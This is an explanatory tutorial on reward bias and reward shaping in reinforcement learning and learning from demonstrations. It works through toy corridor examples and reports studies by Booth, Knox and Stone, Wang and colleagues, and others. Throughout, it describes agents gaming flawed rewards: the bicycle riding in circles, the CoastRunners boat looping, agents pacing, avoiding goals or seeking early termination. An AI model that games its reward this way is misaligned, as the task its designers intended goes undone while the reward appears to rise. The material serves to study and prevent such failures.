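# Reward shaping and the unintended biases of rewards used in learning from demonstrations

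## Rewards, demonstrations and what bias means here

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent receives a number called the reward after each action, and a learning algorithm adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. Learning from demonstrations, or imitation learning, starts from recordings of someone doing the task. Many systems combine the two by having a designer turn the recordings into a reward and then run reinforcement learning on it. The same recordings can yield many different rewards, and some lead the agent to stall, loop or end the attempt early, even though nobody in the recordings does any of these things.

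### States, rewards and returns

Researchers usually describe the setting as a Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in some *state* s, the agent takes an *action* a, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. The agent's *policy* π gives the probability of each action in each state. The *reward* is a number that comes with each step. An *episode* is one attempt at the task, and a *terminal state* is a state that ends the episode.

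For example, *CycleRL* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a controller for a riderless bicycle. The controller reads the bicycle's motion sensors (the state) and sends commands to its actuators (the action) 50 times a second. An episode ends after 64 seconds (3,200 steps), or immediately if the bicycle leans more than 45 degrees. Because the agent's behaviour can end the episode early, it is called a *variable-length episode*. Nearly all the problems with rewards in this field occur in episodes of this kind.

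The agent's aim is to maximise the expected *return*, the sum of the rewards over an episode with later ones counting for less. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, give the usual formula, here with G for the return:

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … (N terms in all)

Here N is the number of steps in the episode and γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as the same reward now.

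The agent partly controls N, and because the sum stops at N, everything after a terminal state counts as zero. That zero is part of the formula, so no designer has to choose it. Ending the episode lowers the agent's return if the rewards it would have collected by continuing are positive, and raises it if they are negative.

### Three uses of demonstrations

*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines imitation learning as acquiring a policy by observing one or more proficient agents, collectively called the expert. The expert may be a person or another program. A *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of the states the expert passed through, usually with the actions it took.

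The simplest way to use demonstrations is to copy them. *Behavioural cloning* trains a policy to predict the expert's action from each recorded state, as one would train any classifier. It uses no reward, so the form of a reward can't distort it. However, the recordings cover only the states that the expert visited, so a policy that drifts away from them has little data to guide its actions.

Demonstrations can also supply the reward for reinforcement learning. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function that would explain the demonstrator's behaviour. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe this as learning why the expert acts as it does, whereas cloning learns only how. *Adversarial imitation learning* trains a classifier, the *discriminator*, to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the demonstrations. It then computes a reward from the classifier's score, which is higher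 when the agent's behaviour is harder to distinguish from the expert's.

In the remaining use, the designer already has a *task reward*, which defines what the agent is meant to achieve, and the demonstrations help the agent learn the task faster. In *Learning From Demonstration*, an early study, Schaal examined, among other things, using demonstrations to prime the agent's estimates of how much return each action will bring. Another way is to add a *shaping term*, an extra reward during training. In the notation of *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, the agent then trains on r′ = r + F, where r is the task reward and F the shaping term. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the original objective remains the standard for judging the result in the classical setting.

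A designer who adds a shaping term can always use r to check whether the agent got better at the task. That check isn't built in when the only reward came from demonstrations. The training reward may rise while the agent does something useless, and someone has to watch the agent or score it with a separate task reward to notice.

DeepMind (2020) describes an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that was given a shaping reward for hitting green blocks along the track and went in circles instead of finishing the race. OpenAI suggested learning from demonstrations as one remedy, since nearly all human players would try to complete the course and an imitator would do the same. This reasoning is fair for behavioural cloning, but only partly right for methods that run reinforcement learning on a reward computed from demonstrations. Although nobody has to write a reward for finishing the race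 in these methods, somebody still has to write the function that turns recordings into rewards.

### Occupancy

To compare an agent with a demonstrator, it helps to have a single object that describes how each of them behaves. The usual one is the *state-action occupancy*: how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits counting for less. In symbols,

ρ(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · P(the agent is in s and takes a at step t)

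where the probability P is the one that results from following the policy, and an episode that has ended contributes nothing further. The expected return is then the sum of ρ(s, a) × r(s, a) over all states and actions. If two policies have the same occupancy, they earn the same return under any reward of this form, including the one the expert had in mind and never told anybody. This is why imitating an occupancy is a sensible goal. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, describe the best-known adversarial method, generative adversarial imitation learning, in these terms: it tries to match the expert's occupancy and doesn't aim to recover the true reward.

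The occupancy also shows why variable episode length causes trouble. For an episode of N steps, the sum of ρ(s, a) over all states and actions is (1 − γᴺ) / (1 − γ), which grows with N. Adding a constant c to the reward at every step changes the return by c times that sum. If all episodes have the same length, every policy's return changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. If the agent can change N, a positive c favors long episodes and a negative c favors short ones. Such constants can then determine what the agent does, though people used to fixed-length problems tend to treat them as unimportant.

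### Reward bias

*Reward bias* here means a preference among behaviours that the form of the reward creates, regardless of what the demonstrations show. Two common kinds are *survival bias*, a preference for longer episodes, and *termination bias*, a preference for ending the episode soon. Both come from the form of the reward, not from the task.

Jena and colleagues ran something close to a direct test of the clause "whatever the demonstrations show". They took an adversarial method whose reward is always negative and fixed the discriminator's output at one half, so that every step earned the same negative reward and the demonstrations had no influence. In the simpler of their grid-world tasks, the agent still learned to complete the task, because finishing stopped the negative rewards. A researcher who saw only the success rate would have credited the imitation. In tasks where the agent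 could also end the episode by a wrong exit, the same method settled on poor policies, even with a discriminator that did learn from demonstrations.

So a bias can make a method look better as easily as it can make it look worse. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic environments for algorithms that learn rewards or imitate, warns that performance is spuriously high when the bias happens to favor the same behavior as the task. It traces the problem to implementations that wrongly assign a value of zero to terminal states. The sign of the learned reward elsewhere then determines whether the agent rushes to end the episode or delays ending it.

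Reward bias is different from errors in the demonstrations. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note that a suboptimal expert can bring bias or errors into the dataset, which the agent may then reproduce. Perfect demonstrations would remove these copied mistakes but not a preference that comes from the sign of the reward. An agent can have both problems at once, which makes them harder to diagnose. Social bias, meaning the unfair treatment of groups of people that a system picks up from its data, is a separate subject.

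### The bicycle that rode in circles

The problem predates adversarial imitation and most of the methods above. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent without demonstrations to balance on a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. A distant goal gives an untrained agent almost nothing to learn from, so in their first experiments they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

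Suppose the agent gets one point for every metre it moves closer to a distant goal and no penalty for moving away. On a circle of radius R, half of each lap brings the bicycle 2R metres closer, and the other half takes it back without penalty. A lap at a radius of 50 metres therefore earns 100 points. If the goal is 1,000 metres away, ten laps earn as much as riding straight there (ignoring discounting), and an eleventh earns more. Randløv and Alstrøm also observed that circles of a suitable size are physically very stable on a bicycle, so circling made balancing easier for the agent.

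Later retellings are a little inexact. Forbes and colleagues, for example, describe the bicycle making small circles near the goal. Wherever the circles were, the agent earned a net reward for riding in a closed loop. If it had lost a point for every metre of retreat, the rewards over each lap would have summed to zero. That is the intuition behind a theorem that Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999. If each state is assigned a number, its *potential*, then adding a shaping term built from the discounted change in potential leaves the best policies unchanged.

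The loop alone explains the bicycle case, but often the end of the episode also plays a part. *Mountain Car* is a standard exercise in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The task reward is −1 per step, and an episode lasts 200 steps unless the car reaches the goal sooner. In an experiment in *BAMDP Shaping* (2024), the agent also received a reward at each step for how far along the track the car was. It learned to avoid the goal, because reaching it would have ended the episode and stopped the extra reward.

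Designers today know about these cases and mostly plan around them. Liu and colleagues give their real bicycle one point for every step it stays up, and weight the rewards for holding the right speed and heading at three and five so that the agent won't settle for a "stand-still" policy. When they removed the survival reward and trained again, the share of episodes in which the bicycle kept its balance barely changed, from 99.90% to 99.99%. They conclude that the survival reward mainly makes training faster and steadier. Balance probably also held because the speed and heading rewards are positive at every step, however badly the bicycle tracks its commands. Together they make up eight of the nine points available per step, so removing the survival reward left most of the incentive to stay up. That incentive does no harm here, because staying up is much of the bicycle's task.

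### A corridor with two exits

The numbers from here on come from a small invented example, a corridor of thirteen cells numbered 0 to 12. Cell 0 is a pit and cell 12 is the goal. The agent starts in cell 2 and moves one cell left or right at each step. If it walks straight, it reaches the goal on its tenth step or the pit on its second. Reaching either ends the episode, and there is no time limit. The task reward is 1 for the step into the goal and 0 for every other step, and γ is 0.99. Every demonstration walks straight to the goal.

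The table compares three behaviours: walking to the goal, walking into the pit, and pacing back and forth forever. It gives the return of each under the task reward and under two rewards that ignore the demonstrations.

| Behaviour | Steps | Task reward | +1 at every step | −1 at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the goal | 10 | 0.91 | 9.56 | −9.56 |
| Walk into the pit | 2 | 0 | 1.99 | −1.99 |
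| Pace for ever | no end | 0 | 100 | −100 |

With a reward of +1 at every step, the best behaviour is to pace, which is a pure case of survival bias. With −1 at every step, the best behaviour is to enter the pit, so a designer who noticed the pacing and flipped the sign to fix it would get an agent that heads for the pit. Reaching the goal is second best under both rewards. Without the pit, the −1 reward looks excellent, because reaching the goal is then the only way to end the episode.

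Constant rewards are an extreme case. A reward computed from demonstrations will normally be higher for the steps that the demonstrator took, but the difference may not be large enough to outweigh the effect of length. We can't tell from the recordings alone, because they contain only ten state-action pairs, a step to the right in each of cells 2 to 11. They include no steps to the left and no visits to cell 1, so the rewards for those come from the formula the designer chose or from how a neural network happens to extrapolate.

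Researchers have trained agents on tasks similar to the toy corridor. In one of the grid worlds that Jena and colleagues used, the agent must cross a room with lava near the walls, and touching either the lava or the goal ends the episode. Their demonstrations were 1,000 runs of about ten steps each, in which a trained expert agent headed for the goal.

### The order of the choices

A designer who wants to train such an agent must first choose whether to write the reward by hand, compute it from demonstrations, or add demonstrations to a task reward. A designer who writes it by hand must decide what each step, success and failure are worth, and one who adds demonstrations to a task reward must do so without changing the goal. If a discriminator supplies the reward, the designer must next choose the *reward formula*, the function that turns the discriminator's output into a number, and in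 particular whether that number can be positive, negative or both. When the episode ends, the designer can then either keep the default reward of zero or have the agent pass into an *absorbing state*, an artificial state that it never leaves and that can carry a reward of its own.

Some designers skip the discriminator and reward the agent for staying close to a recording or for making progress along it, and others infer the reward that the demonstrator seems to have been pursuing. The same questions arise for language models trained from example answers, where the model's own output determines when the answer ends. The designer can test any of these rewards for bias, and it is easiest to start before any training, which takes three sums in the corridor example.

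## Writing a reward by hand, and how it goes wrong

A designer who writes a reward usually knows what success is. The simplest reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else, but an untrained agent rarely reaches the goal, so most designers add other terms. Progress terms reward the agent for getting closer or for finishing a subgoal, such as picking up a key. A time penalty subtracts from the reward at every step, and safety terms subtract from it for falls or collisions. The reward is then a weighted sum of these terms, and the designer has to choose the weights.

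People who write rewards by hand mostly do it by trial and error. They train an agent, watch it, change a weight and train again. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) and found that 92% had designed their latest reward this way.

Choosing reward weights is hard even without training an agent to test them. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) had 11 practitioners tune the eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulator in which a craft must land between two flags. The participants saw pairs of recorded landings, along with which landing an expert preferred and the return of each under their current weights. They each adjusted the weights 40 to 50 times on average, and the researchers then trained agents on the final rewards.

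Five participants had no further help, and their agents landed on the pad in 20% of trials on average, with a standard error of 20 points. Rounding aside, those figures mean that one participant's reward worked every time and the other four never did. The other six participants also saw a single score for how well their reward's ranking of the landings agreed with the expert's, and their agents landed on the pad in 63% of trials on average. The groups were very small, but all the participants had master's degrees or doctorates and used reinforcement learning in their work.

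### Penalties and bonuses in the corridor

Suppose the corridor's designer wants the agent to hurry and adds a penalty of 0.2 per step to the goal reward of 1. Walking to the goal takes ten steps and earns 1 − 10 × 0.2 = −1.0. Walking into the pit takes two steps and earns −0.4, so the agent should choose the pit. Discounting at 0.99 changes each figure by less than 0.01. DeepMind attributes failures like this to the task specification rather than the learning algorithm. That is clearly right here, since a better algorithm would only learn to walk into the pit sooner.

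The designer can repair the reward by changing any one of three weights. The table gives the value of each weight at which the goal becomes the better choice, with γ = 0.99 and the other weights unchanged.

| Weight to change | Enough from cell 2 | Enough from cell 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Step penalty (now 0.2) | below 0.12 | below 0.095 |
| Goal reward (now 1) | above 1.66 | above 2.09 |
| Penalty for the pit (now 0) | above 0.61 | above 0.99 |

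The last column covers cell 1 because an exploring agent will sometimes step left into it, and from there the pit is one step away and the goal is eleven. A designer who tunes the weights by watching trained agents walk from cell 2 could settle on a goal reward of 1.8 and never notice that the agent walks into the pit whenever it starts from cell 1. The values also depend on the length of the corridor. If the goal were 20 steps away, the step penalty would have to stay below about 0.056, ignoring discounting. It takes a minute to solve for the point where two outcomes give the same return, and researchers have used the same idea to check published rewards for self-driving cars.

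A bonus can cause the opposite problem. Suppose the designer drops the penalty and instead gives 0.1 for every step that ends in cell 10 or 11, to draw the agent towards the goal. An agent that walks straight through collects 0.2 on the way and then 1 for reaching the goal, while one that steps back and forth between the two cells for 200 steps collects 20. With γ = 0.99 and no time limit, continuing to pace is always worth 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10, while stepping into the goal is worth 1.

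The designer can fix this by cutting the bonus below 0.01 or raising the goal reward above 10. Both thresholds hold only for this discount factor. At γ = 0.999, the goal reward would have to exceed 100. A safer fix is to give the bonus only once per episode, the first time the agent gets near, or to build it from potentials so that it can't accumulate over a loop.

### Thirty experts and a thirsty agent

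Booth and colleagues found that people who know the field make much the same mistakes in a world hardly bigger than the thirteen-cell corridor. They recruited 30 participants, most of them PhD students, from four US research universities and gave each an hour to train an agent for a grid world called Hungry Thirsty. The grid has food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, it can't eat while thirsty, and at every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry.

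Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings, and a reward for each of four states: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. Every algorithm on offer could learn with the score itself as the reward, but 97% of participants wrote a more elaborate one.

The researchers then computed the best policy under each submitted reward and checked whether it scored as well as the best possible policy. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. So 53% of the experts wrote a reward that encoded the wrong task in at least some layouts.

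Every episode in Hungry Thirsty lasts 200 steps, so the agent can't gain anything by shortening or prolonging it. The trouble came from rewards that made it worthwhile to stay put. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, which they considered best, and −1 for being both, which they considered worst. They thought being hungry was better than being thirsty, so they gave 0.3 for being only hungry and −0.35 for being only thirsty. Each number is a sensible rating of its situation, but the best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and keep drinking, which earns 0.3 a step. If the agent goes for food, it risks becoming thirsty far from the water and getting −1 for each step back while it is both hungry and thirsty.

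Most participants (83%) graded situations this way, and Booth and colleagues consider it the main cause of the invalid rewards. Only 30% ever mentioned that rewards add up over time. One of them explained that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, but then submitted a reward that gave 0.5 for that state.

A reward can also encode the right task but suit only the algorithm its designer used, which Booth and colleagues call overfitting. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had abandoned an earlier reward that did better with at least one of three standard algorithms. The bar for "better" was fairly low, at 20,000 more non-hungry steps over 5,000 training episodes, or four per episode, and testing three algorithms gave each participant three chances to meet it.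 Some differences were much larger, though. One participant gave up a reward that scored 138,092 with the DDQN algorithm for one that scored 1,031.

A larger experiment without participants supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained agents on 5,196 rewards for Hungry Thirsty, once with a discount factor of 0.99 and once with 0.8, and ranked the rewards by the score the agents accumulated during training. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, so how well a reward worked at one discount factor barely predicted how well it worked at the other. The scores cover all of training, so they reflect how fast an agent learns as well as how it finally behaves. Still, when two algorithms are compared on a reward tuned with one of them, that one is likely to look better than it is.

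One response is to take written rewards less literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) treats the reward as evidence of what its designer wanted, given the environment the designer had in mind, and infers the true objective from it. Booth and colleagues point out that a reward that is right for adjacent corners but wrong for opposite ones is a good argument for this approach.

### Rewards from a human trainer

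In some systems, a person watches the agent and presses one key to reward it and another to punish it, instead of writing a reward formula. The agent learns to predict these signals and uses the predictions as its reward.

People who train an agent with reward and punishment tend to give more reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone reexamined two earlier experiments, in which 27 people had taught an agent to play Tetris and 19 had taught one to drive the underpowered car in Mountain Car. Of these 46 trainers, 45 gave more reward than punishment in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear ten lines in a game gave mostly reward.

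If a trainer rewards steps forward more than they punish steps back, the agent can earn more by looping than by reaching the goal. Suppose a trainer in the corridor gives 1 for every step to the right and −0.5 for every step to the left. At cell 11, the agent can step into the goal for a final reward of 1, or step left and right forever, gaining 0.5 per round trip. At γ = 0.99, the loop has a total discounted reward of about 25. The trainer would have to punish each step left by more than 0.97 to make finishing the better choice. Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem.

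The first test used reward models learned from the 19 Mountain Car trainers. With no discounting (γ = 1), all 19 models produced agents with the worst possible performance, and with γ = 0.99, 18 of them did. Those trainers had been rewarding an agent that considered only the next reward, and they might have trained a more far-sighted one differently. So in a second experiment, 42 people recruited online trained agents live in a 30-cell grid world, each with one of five discount factors. Success still fell as γ rose, even though trainers of the far-sighted agents adapted by punishing more. The reward models of 35 of the 42 trainers contained at least one loop of moves with a positive total reward, including those of half the trainers who gave mostly punishment.

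Earlier researchers had mostly avoided the problem, without naming it, by discounting future rewards far more heavily than usual. Most used discount factors between 0.7 and 0.9, and a method called TAMER uses 0, so its agent takes the action with the highest predicted immediate reward. According to an account of TAMER from the University of Texas at Austin, one reason is that a trainer's feedback can already be a complete judgement of how desirable the behaviour is in the long run. In the corridor example, any γ below about 0.82 gets the agent to the goal. The loop still yields reward, but the agent gives too little weight to later rewards for repeating the loop to be worthwhile.

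The drawback is that the trainer has to teach every move, because an agent that looks only one step ahead learns what to do in each cell but not where it is supposed to end up. Knox and Stone (2014) tested this in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. They first changed the grid world so that reaching the goal sent the agent back to the start, with more rewards to come. Agents with γ = 0.99 then learned as well as the short-sighted ones. Knox and Stone next blocked the usual path for the agents that had learned the task. Nine of the 19 agents with γ = 0.99 found another way to the goal, compared with one of 14 with γ = 0.9 and none with a lower γ.

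Heavy discounting is therefore a reasonable workaround when a person corrects every move and the environment won't change. It is a poor choice if the agent must handle situations its trainer didn't foresee, which is usually why people use reinforcement learning.

### Rewards written by language models

Since 2023, designers have increasingly used language models to write reward functions. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, gave GPT-4 the source code of a simulated environment and a sentence describing the task, and asked for a reward function in Python. Their system generates 16 candidates and trains an agent on each. It then returns the best one to the model with a summary of how each term and the task score changed during training, and asks for 16 improved versions. Each search runs for five rounds. On 83% of 29 robot tasks, the resulting rewards outperformed those written by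 the researchers who designed the tasks. The average normalised improvement was 52%.

The search selects candidates by task score, which is a real safeguard because a reward that teaches the agent to stall will normally score lower than one that doesn't. But each search takes 80 training runs, and the selection does nothing to make the individual rewards sound. One reward that Ma and colleagues print, for a robot hand turning an object, adds 0.5 times a rotation term and 0.3 times a distance term and subtracts 0.2 times an "angular velocity penalty". The penalty applies above a speed of 0.5, but its formula makes it shrink as the speed grows, from full size just above the threshold to less than 1% of that at a speed of 1.5. It therefore discourages moderate spinning but barely penalizes fast spinning. A person skimming the code could miss this because the penalty's name and weight look plausible.

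Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, looked at what goes wrong when a model gets only one attempt. Most of their tasks were MiniGrid puzzles, small grid worlds in which the agent has to, say, find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They found two common kinds of failure and a rarer one:

- *Reward flooding*: small rewards at every step swamp the reward for finishing. One function gave 0.02 for each step forward, and the agent walked in circles and solved about 5% of its puzzles.
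- *Misreading the environment*: the function uses the wrong number for an action, for example, or information that the environment doesn't provide.
- *Weak shaping*: the added rewards are too small to guide the agent. This was rare and hard to tell apart from ordinary training trouble.

Flooding has the same problem as the corridor's bonus. At the discount factor of 0.99 that the researchers used, receiving 0.02 per step forever is worth 2, twice the most that MiniGrid gives for solving a puzzle.

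Their remedy is to debug the reward. The system trains an agent on the model's first attempt for 500 episodes and applies simple rules to the results. If the average reward per episode is above 0.5 but the agent succeeds less than 20% of the time, the system warns of reward hacking, meaning the agent may be collecting reward without doing the task. If the reward and the success rate are both below 0.1, it warns that the shaping may be too weak. The model receives its old code, the numbers and the warnings, and writes a new version, up to three times. A fresh agent then trains on the final version for 3,000 episodes. The table shows average success rates over ten runs, with Claude Haiku 4.5 writing the rewards.

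| Task | No shaping | Model, one attempt | Model, after debugging | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Debugging appears to have worked very well in the first two rows. In the other two, the agent did best with no shaping, and the hand-written rewards didn't help either. Both are navigation tasks with no key to fetch or door to open, so they have fewer natural milestones to reward.

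Wang and colleagues then ran several controls that weaken their headline result. The debugging prompt included a general list of common mistakes, which the one-attempt prompt lacked. When they kept the list and the numbers but removed the specific warnings, the score on KeyCorridor was still 70.7%. With the numbers alone, it fell to 11.5%.

They also added the same list and a complete description of the environment to the one-attempt prompt, and tried three models on DoorKey and KeyCorridor. The misreading errors disappeared from the rewards they evaluated. DeepSeek V4 Pro reached 99.5% on DoorKey at the first attempt, which left nothing to debug. On KeyCorridor, debugging raised Claude Opus 5 from 84.2% to 99.9% but lowered Haiku from 52.1% to 46.5%. None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Much of the original gain therefore probably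 came from telling the model in advance what tends to go wrong, which takes a paragraph of text.

The warnings can also do harm. Wang and colleagues tried the method on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, that only have to run or hop forward. These tasks have no finish line, so the recorded success rate was always zero, while the average reward was around 2,000. The system therefore warned of reward hacking in every round, and the model removed reward terms that had been helping. Hopper ended with an average return of 525, compared with 882 for agents that trained for the same number of episodes on the simulator's default reward. Replacing the faulty rule with one that tracked the trend in the return stopped the false alarms, but Hopper did no better.

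## Adding demonstrations to a task reward without changing the goal

We can add demonstrations to a task reward by giving the agent a bonus for behaving like the demonstrator. However, the agent might then collect the bonus forever, as it did with the bonus near the corridor's goal. The theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell rules this out for bonuses built from potentials, which can come from any source, including demonstrations. The theorem holds only under certain conditions, which are easy to break by accident.

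### The theorem and its proof

Write Φ(s) for the potential of state s. Whenever the agent moves from s to s′, add

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the task reward, with the same γ that the agent learns with. The theorem says that any policy that is optimal with this term is also optimal without it, whatever numbers Φ contains.

The proof only needs addition. Suppose an episode runs from s₀ through s₁ and s₂ to a final state z. The discounted sum of the shaping terms is

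[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(z) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(z) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, multiplied by the same power of γ, so it cancels. In *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ (2017) shows that γᴺΦ(z) − Φ(s₀) remains after an episode of any length N, where s₀ is the starting state and z is the final state. The first term is zero if the final state has a potential of zero. In an endless episode, it disappears because γᴺ shrinks towards zero, as long as the potentials are bounded. The shaped return is then G − Φ(s₀). The agent doesn't choose where it starts, so every policy's return from a given start shifts by the same constant, and the ranking of policies doesn't change.

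Suppose an agent can loop between two states, A with potential 0 and B with potential 1, and γ is 0.99. Stepping from A to B adds 0.99 × 1 − 0 = 0.99. Stepping back adds 0.99 × 0 − 1 = −1, which is discounted to −0.99 because it comes one step later. The two cancel, so looping gains nothing. If a programmer forgets the γ and adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s) instead, each lap gains 0.01, and looping forever is worth about 0.50 after discounting. With potentials of 0 and 10, it would be worth about 5, more than the 0.91 from reaching the corridor's goal.

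Logged rewards can still look alarming when nothing is wrong. Suppose the potential of each corridor cell is minus its distance from the goal. An agent that paces between cells 2 and 3 then gets 1.09 for each step right and −0.90 for each step left, so it seems to gain reward on every round trip. Over an endless episode, the discounted sum of these rewards is exactly 10. Walking to the goal also earns 10 from the shaping term, plus 0.91 from the task reward, so walking is better by the same 0.91 as before.

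### No other form is safe everywhere

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a partial converse. Any shaping term that doesn't have this form changes the best policy in at least one environment. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* add that this proof relies on an assumption about the transition dynamics, and that Jenner and colleagues reached a similar result in 2022 with weaker assumptions.

The converse still allows shaping terms that aren't based on potentials to be safe in particular environments. Cutting the corridor's bonus below 0.01 made it safe, and a constant reward at every step is safe if all episodes have the same length. But unlike with potentials, the designer has to know something about the environment's transitions or rewards to tell that such a term is safe, and a designer who knew them well would have less need of reinforcement learning.

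The theorem also means that two rewards can look very different and still rank all policies the same way, so some methods for comparing rewards are designed to ignore such differences.

### The same effect from better starting estimates

Many reinforcement learning algorithms keep a table of *Q-values*, estimates of the return the agent will get if it takes a given action in a given state. These estimates often start at zero. Wiewiora (2011) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, first published in 2003, that shaping with a fixed potential has the same effect as adding Φ(s) to the starting estimates.

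Wiewiora compares two learners. One receives the task reward plus the shaping term and starts from ordinary estimates. The other receives only the task reward but starts with Φ(s) added to every estimate for state s. After a step from s to s′, each learner corrects its estimate by a fraction of its prediction error. The first learner's error includes the shaping term, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The second learner's error includes the same two terms because its estimates for s′ and s contain Φ(s′) and Φ(s). If both go through the same experiences, they make the same corrections throughout training.

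They also choose actions in the same way if the choice depends only on the differences between the estimates in a state, because the extra Φ(s) changes all of those estimates by the same amount. The usual rules meet this condition, such as taking the best action with occasional random moves.

Where the equivalence holds, a designer can set the starting estimates in the table instead of adding a shaping term. But a neural network has no such table, and setting its initial outputs to chosen values is harder than adding a term to the reward, so Wiewiora expects shaping to remain useful when states are continuous. The equivalence also requires a fixed potential. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, note that potentials that change during training can preserve the best policy but are no longer equivalent to changing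 the starting estimates.

### Turning demonstrations into potentials

The ideal potential for a state is the return that the best policy would get from there. With that choice, the task reward and shaping term sum to zero for every best action and to less than zero for every other action, so the agent only has to look one step ahead. In the corridor, cell 10 would have a potential of 0.99 and cell 11 would have 1, so a step from cell 10 to cell 11 would earn 0.99 × 1 − 0.99 = 0. Nobody knows these values before training, but a demonstration contains some information about them.

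Brys and colleagues (2015) gave a state and action a high potential if the demonstrator took the same action in a similar state. In the corridor, stepping right would have a high potential in cells 2 to 11, and stepping left would have none anywhere. Suay and colleagues (2016) first used inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward from the demonstrations, then built the potential from that reward. This takes more work, but an inferred reward can also give guidance in states unlike any in the recordings. Other researchers have started from the preferences of vision-language models.

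*D-Shape* (Wang, Warnell and Stone, 2023) needs only one demonstration, which doesn't have to include actions. At each step, the agent observes its own state and the state the demonstrator reached at the next time step, which serves as a temporary goal. The potential is minus the distance between the two. Because the temporary goal is part of what the agent observes, the potential is still a fixed function of the state, and the theorem applies. The agent also learns by treating states it actually reached as if they had been the goals and recalculating the shaping term to match. The task reward doesn't depend on these goals, so the best actions are the same whichever goal the agent is given.

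The researchers tested D-Shape on square grids of 10, 20 and 30 cells a side. The agent had up to 500 steps to get from one corner to the opposite one, with a reward of −1 per step. With an optimal demonstration, D-Shape learned faster than plain Q-learning, an adapted version of Brys and colleagues' method, and two other ways of using the demonstration. The researchers then removed parts of D-Shape in turn and found that most of the improvement came from the potential-based shaping and the rest from the imaginary goals. Showing the agent the demonstrator's state without either of these didn't help.

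The poor demonstrations led to a wrong cell, up to 6 steps from the true goal on the two smaller grids and up to 12 on the largest. D-Shape still reached the best possible return every time. However, even the worst demonstrations went at least two-thirds of the way to the goal, so they were more incomplete than misleading.

For comparison, the researchers gave another agent the negative distance to the demonstrator's state as an ordinary reward, without potentials. This agent also learned the task from all four demonstrations, but more slowly. But when they raised the weight on this reward to 25, the agent moved away from the best policy. A simple imitation bonus can therefore work well if its weight is right, and the main benefit of potentials is that the designer can get the weight wrong without changing the goal.

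Potentials can also come from video. In *Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data*, Malysheva, Kudenko and Shpilman (2020) trained a simulated two-legged body to run. They marked the positions of the knees and feet by hand in a YouTube video of a person running, then set the potential higher the closer the agent's joints were to those positions. After 12 hours of training, the agent ran twice as fast as a strong baseline without shaping, and it was still ahead after 24 hours.

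Next, they replaced the person with a poor demonstrator, their own baseline agent after 12 hours of training. At 12 hours, the new agent was about as fast as an agent trained without shaping, so the weak demonstration had little effect. By 20 hours, the new agent was running more than twice as fast as its demonstrator. An agent rewarded only for resembling the slow runner would have earned no extra reward for running faster.

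### Potentials at the end of an episode

The term γᴺΦ(z) remains at the end of the proof, and it is harmless only if the final state's potential is zero. Designers can miss this because the formula for Φ usually gives every state a number, including the states that end the episode. The table shows the corridor's returns under the task reward alone and with each of three potentials added.

| Behaviour | Task reward only | Φ = cell number ÷ 12, but 0 at both exits | Φ = 5 at the pit, 0 elsewhere | Φ = 20 at both exits, 0 elsewhere |
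|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the goal | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 19.00 |
| Walk into the pit | 0 | −0.17 | 4.90 | 19.60 |
| Pace for ever | 0 | −0.17 | 0 | 0 |

The second column of numbers is the task reward minus 0.17, the potential of the starting cell, so the ranking doesn't change. In the third column, the pit's potential of 5 is worth 0.99² × 5 = 4.90, so the agent's best option is to walk into the pit.

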